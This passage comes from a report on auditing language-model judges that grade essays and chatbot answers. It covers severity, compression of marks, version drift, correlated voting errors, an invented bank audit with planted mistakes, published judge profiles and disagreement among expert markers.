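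Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed on the marks from the judge Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's severity from 100 human-marked essays and added the difference back to its marks. This cut the wrongful fails to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed. A constant correction fixes the judge's average mark but not its disagreements with human markers about individual essays.

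The judges seemed too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. They gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Some of this would happen with any second marker. An essay is in the top fifth partly because it is good and partly because its marker was generous, so the next mark will tend to be lower. To test for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' marks with the other person's. The pattern held in two of the four sets, vanished in the third and reversed in the fourth, so an evaluator has to check for it on their own essays.

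How harshly a judge marks depends on the whole set-up, so it isn't safe to assume that AI is generally harsher or more generous than people. Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than people on the ENEM essays, whereas Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. The study behind that article, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 biology essays under four prompting set-ups. Seven of the eight combinations gave higher average marks than the academics did. GPT-5.1 was 3.6 points out of 100 harsher than the academics in one set-up, but 7.3 points more generous when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat.

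ChatGPT also compressed the biology marks. The study's statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person gave 50, and about 67 to one that a person gave 80. Each essay had only one human marker, so the same statistical effect exaggerates the compression here, but a one-point difference between a weak essay and an excellent one is still alarming.

Sunkavalli's audit also compared halo in judges' marks with halo in trained people's marks. The planned comparison suggested that judges had at least as much, but the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When both marked the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli ran this second check only after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo in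 six inexpensive judges.

In another planned test, adjusting for severity didn't reliably change which judges agreed best with people, although the test could only have detected large changes. An evaluator can therefore choose a judge first and correct its severity afterwards.

### When the model behind the judge changes

Replacing a judge with a newer version can shift every grade. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, and all five pairs differed in severity by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. The newer version of Amazon's Nova Lite graded 125 points higher than the older one. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its average fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

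Agreement changed along with severity in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same. But a change in agreement doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or by how much.

A fixed anchor set, a small collection of answers that the judge grades again whenever something changes, does show this. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. It's best to run the old and new versions side by side, but this isn't always possible. During the study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English essays. All the models ran on one company's platform, so changes to the platform may have caused part of the shifts.

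A more capable model isn't always a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the largest Qwen3 judge was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (68% versus 46%), but both scored about 77% on PandaLM, a set of everyday comparisons.

### Why extra votes add little

Repeated calls to one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy less than it would if the mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, a judge that is right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 94% of the time with five votes.

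*When the Judge Changes* measured this with an error correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 when the votes' errors are independent and 1 when all the votes on a question are right or wrong together. On LLMBar it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that $K$ correlated votes are worth:

$$K_{\text{effective}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K - 1)\rho}$$

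If votes are correlated at $\rho = 0.7$, five are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 1.43. Under the study's model of correlated voting, five such votes would raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to only 80.7%. This voting model seems reliable because its predictions for real panels on LLMBar were typically within 0.8 points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points.

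Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* shows why this is hard to avoid. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked psychology exam essays from three British universities. Agreement between any two models was above 0.74, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Agreement between the pooled AI marks and the human marks was only 0.33 to 0.61, depending on the university. Every model gave middling marks to the best and worst essays, so pooling their marks didn't correct this error.

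Some of the gap may be noise in the human marks, but agreement among models is poor evidence that they are right. Extra votes stabilise a judge whose verdicts vary at random, but beyond that, the money is better spent on human labels.

### A worked audit

To find out what a judge's grades respond to, an evaluator has to change the answers. Suppose a bank wants to use a judge to mark its chatbot's answers about mortgages as correct or incorrect. It could test two candidate judges like this:

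1. Have two experts label 200 real answers independently and settle their disagreements. Include plenty of wrong answers, even if the chatbot rarely gives them.
2. Restyle each answer without changing what it claims, turning neat answers into rough ones and rough answers into neat ones.
3. Put one realistic mistake, such as a wrong interest rate, into each correct answer and leave everything else alone.
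4. Show the judge each correct answer beside its altered copy, in both orders.
5. Set aside 50 labelled answers as anchors, and grade them again after every change to the model or the prompt.

The experts should check the edits without knowing their purpose. The judge should also grade some unchanged answers twice, as a baseline.

In this invented example, the experts found 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The correct ones were usually neat, as they often are in real data. The table shows how many answers each judge marked correctly:

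| Answers | Number | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and neat | 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Correct but rough | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Incorrect but neat | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Incorrect and rough | 80 | 64 | 76 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 160 |

Both judges agree with the experts 80% of the time, and both have a kappa of 0.60. The two middle rows already suggest that Judge B is passing neat answers and failing rough ones. This breakdown costs nothing once the labels exist, but those rows contain only 40 answers, and the rough ones may differ in other ways. The edits provide a proper test:

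| Test | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when the prompt is repeated | 96% | 99% |
| Same verdict after restyling | 93% | 20% |
| Passed answer fails once it contains a mistake | 78% | 14% |
| Picks the correct answer over its altered copy in both orders | 80% | 12% |
| Anchors passed before and after a model update (experts pass 25 of 50) | 25 → 18 | 25 → 25 |

Judge A mostly tracks content. Restyling the answers changes only slightly more of its verdicts than chance does. It catches most of the planted mistakes, but the 22% it misses could be too many for mortgage advice. Judge B tracks polish, and when two answers are equally neat, it mostly picks by position. Its excellent repeatability is not evidence of competence, because it makes the same mistakes every time.

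Judge A became harsher after the update. If the seven lost passes were the only verdicts that changed, chance is an unlikely explanation. The bank should therefore measure Judge A's error rates again before it corrects any pass rates. It shouldn't switch to Judge B just because B's grades stayed the same.

The difference between the judges would matter if the bank used them to compare two chatbots. Suppose one always writes neatly but is right half the time, and the other writes roughly but is right 90% of the time. At the rates in the first table, Judge A would pass 50% of the neat chatbot's answers and 74% of the rough one's. Judge B would pass 87.5% of the neat chatbot's answers and 18.5% of the rough one's, so it would score the less accurate chatbot much higher.

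If only Judge B were available, the bank could try the debiasing prompts and style adjustments described earlier, or supply reference answers. Another option, described in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), is to recalibrate a judge's confidence against human labels within groups such as long answers. The bank would need to audit the judge again after any of these changes. If a judge misses 86% of planted mistakes, its judgments contain little information about correctness that a correction could recover.

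### Published profiles of seven judges

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tests seven judges in much the same way. GPT-4o wrote explanations of correct answers to 2,092 questions, then a flawed version of each with one planted error. The error was an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. The benchmark also includes polished versions and versions in which only the flawed explanation is padded to about twice its length.

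Most judges scored above 90% on most of the tests, so the clearest differences come from 245 harder questions. In the last two columns, a judge had to be right both times:

| Judge | Invented fact | Exaggerated claim | Missing qualification | With and without padding | In both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 90% | 59% | 85% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 91% | 62% | 71% | 62% |
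| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 72% | 56% | 66% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 74% | 67% | 32% | 35% |

The two Gemini models are the closest real counterpart to the invented judges. On a separate set of 139 questions, Pro was 71% accurate overall and Flash was 72% accurate, but Pro was much better at catching exaggerated claims. That difference matters for grading summaries of medical research, and the overall scores don't show it.

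One weakness of the profiles is that at least one of these judges had got each of the harder questions wrong, so the scores partly reflect how the team selected those questions. Another is that the "right both times" rule mixes two problems, so Llama's 32% doesn't separate the cases where padding changed a correct verdict from those where Llama was wrong from the start. The bank's audit keeps those figures separate for this reason.

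The study also concludes that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge notices missing qualifications. On the questions in the separate set that tested this, GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge overall, scored 52%, and Sonnet 4.5, the strongest, scored 37%. But guessing would score 50%, and there were only 30 such questions, so GPT-4o-mini may not have noticed the omissions at all. The safer conclusion is that even the strongest judge often missed them, which fits the earlier finding that judges rarely react when someone deletes a "may".

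### When the experts disagree

All of these tests depend on human labels, and experts don't always agree on what a good answer is. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. Agreement among the examiners was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Three leading models agreed more closely, at 0.77.

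The models weren't necessarily better graders. On ten of the answers, the examiners and the models agreed equally well, at 0.75. The difference came from the five answers to one question, where some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the law that decided it. The official rules don't specify how to grade such answers. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 graded roughly as the first two examiners did, and none consistently graded as the third did.

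This shows how a panel of models can make a contested question look settled, although with so few answers and a single dissenter, it can't show that models generally ignore minority opinions. An evaluator who keeps only the experts' majority verdict will hide the same disagreement. It's better to record each expert's grade and report the disputed answers separately, or to rewrite the rubric to cover them.

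Agreement between experts also indicates how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *When the Judge Changes*, the best judge on PandaLM had a kappa of 0.75 with people, while people had a kappa of 0.92 with each other, so the judge clearly had room to improve. On a set of technical support questions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.56. Once a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other, a further rise in kappa may only mean that it has learned their habits.

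One of those habits could be rewarding polish, since a professional-looking draft at first impressed even the legal examiners in Poland. But the OPRAISE results suggest that experts don't always reward it. AI marks were higher for essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences or more connecting words. These effects were small but statistically reliable. Human marks had almost no relationship with the same features, but noise in those marks would weaken any such relationship, so the real difference between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

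Evaluators can reduce the influence of the experts' taste by asking them to check each claim against a trusted source and mark the exact sentence that is wrong, rather than give an overall impression. The experts can also grade plain-text versions of the answers when layout isn't part of the task. Tests that use planted mistakes depend less on the experts' taste, because the evaluator knows what changed and the experts only have to confirm that the change makes the answer wrong.
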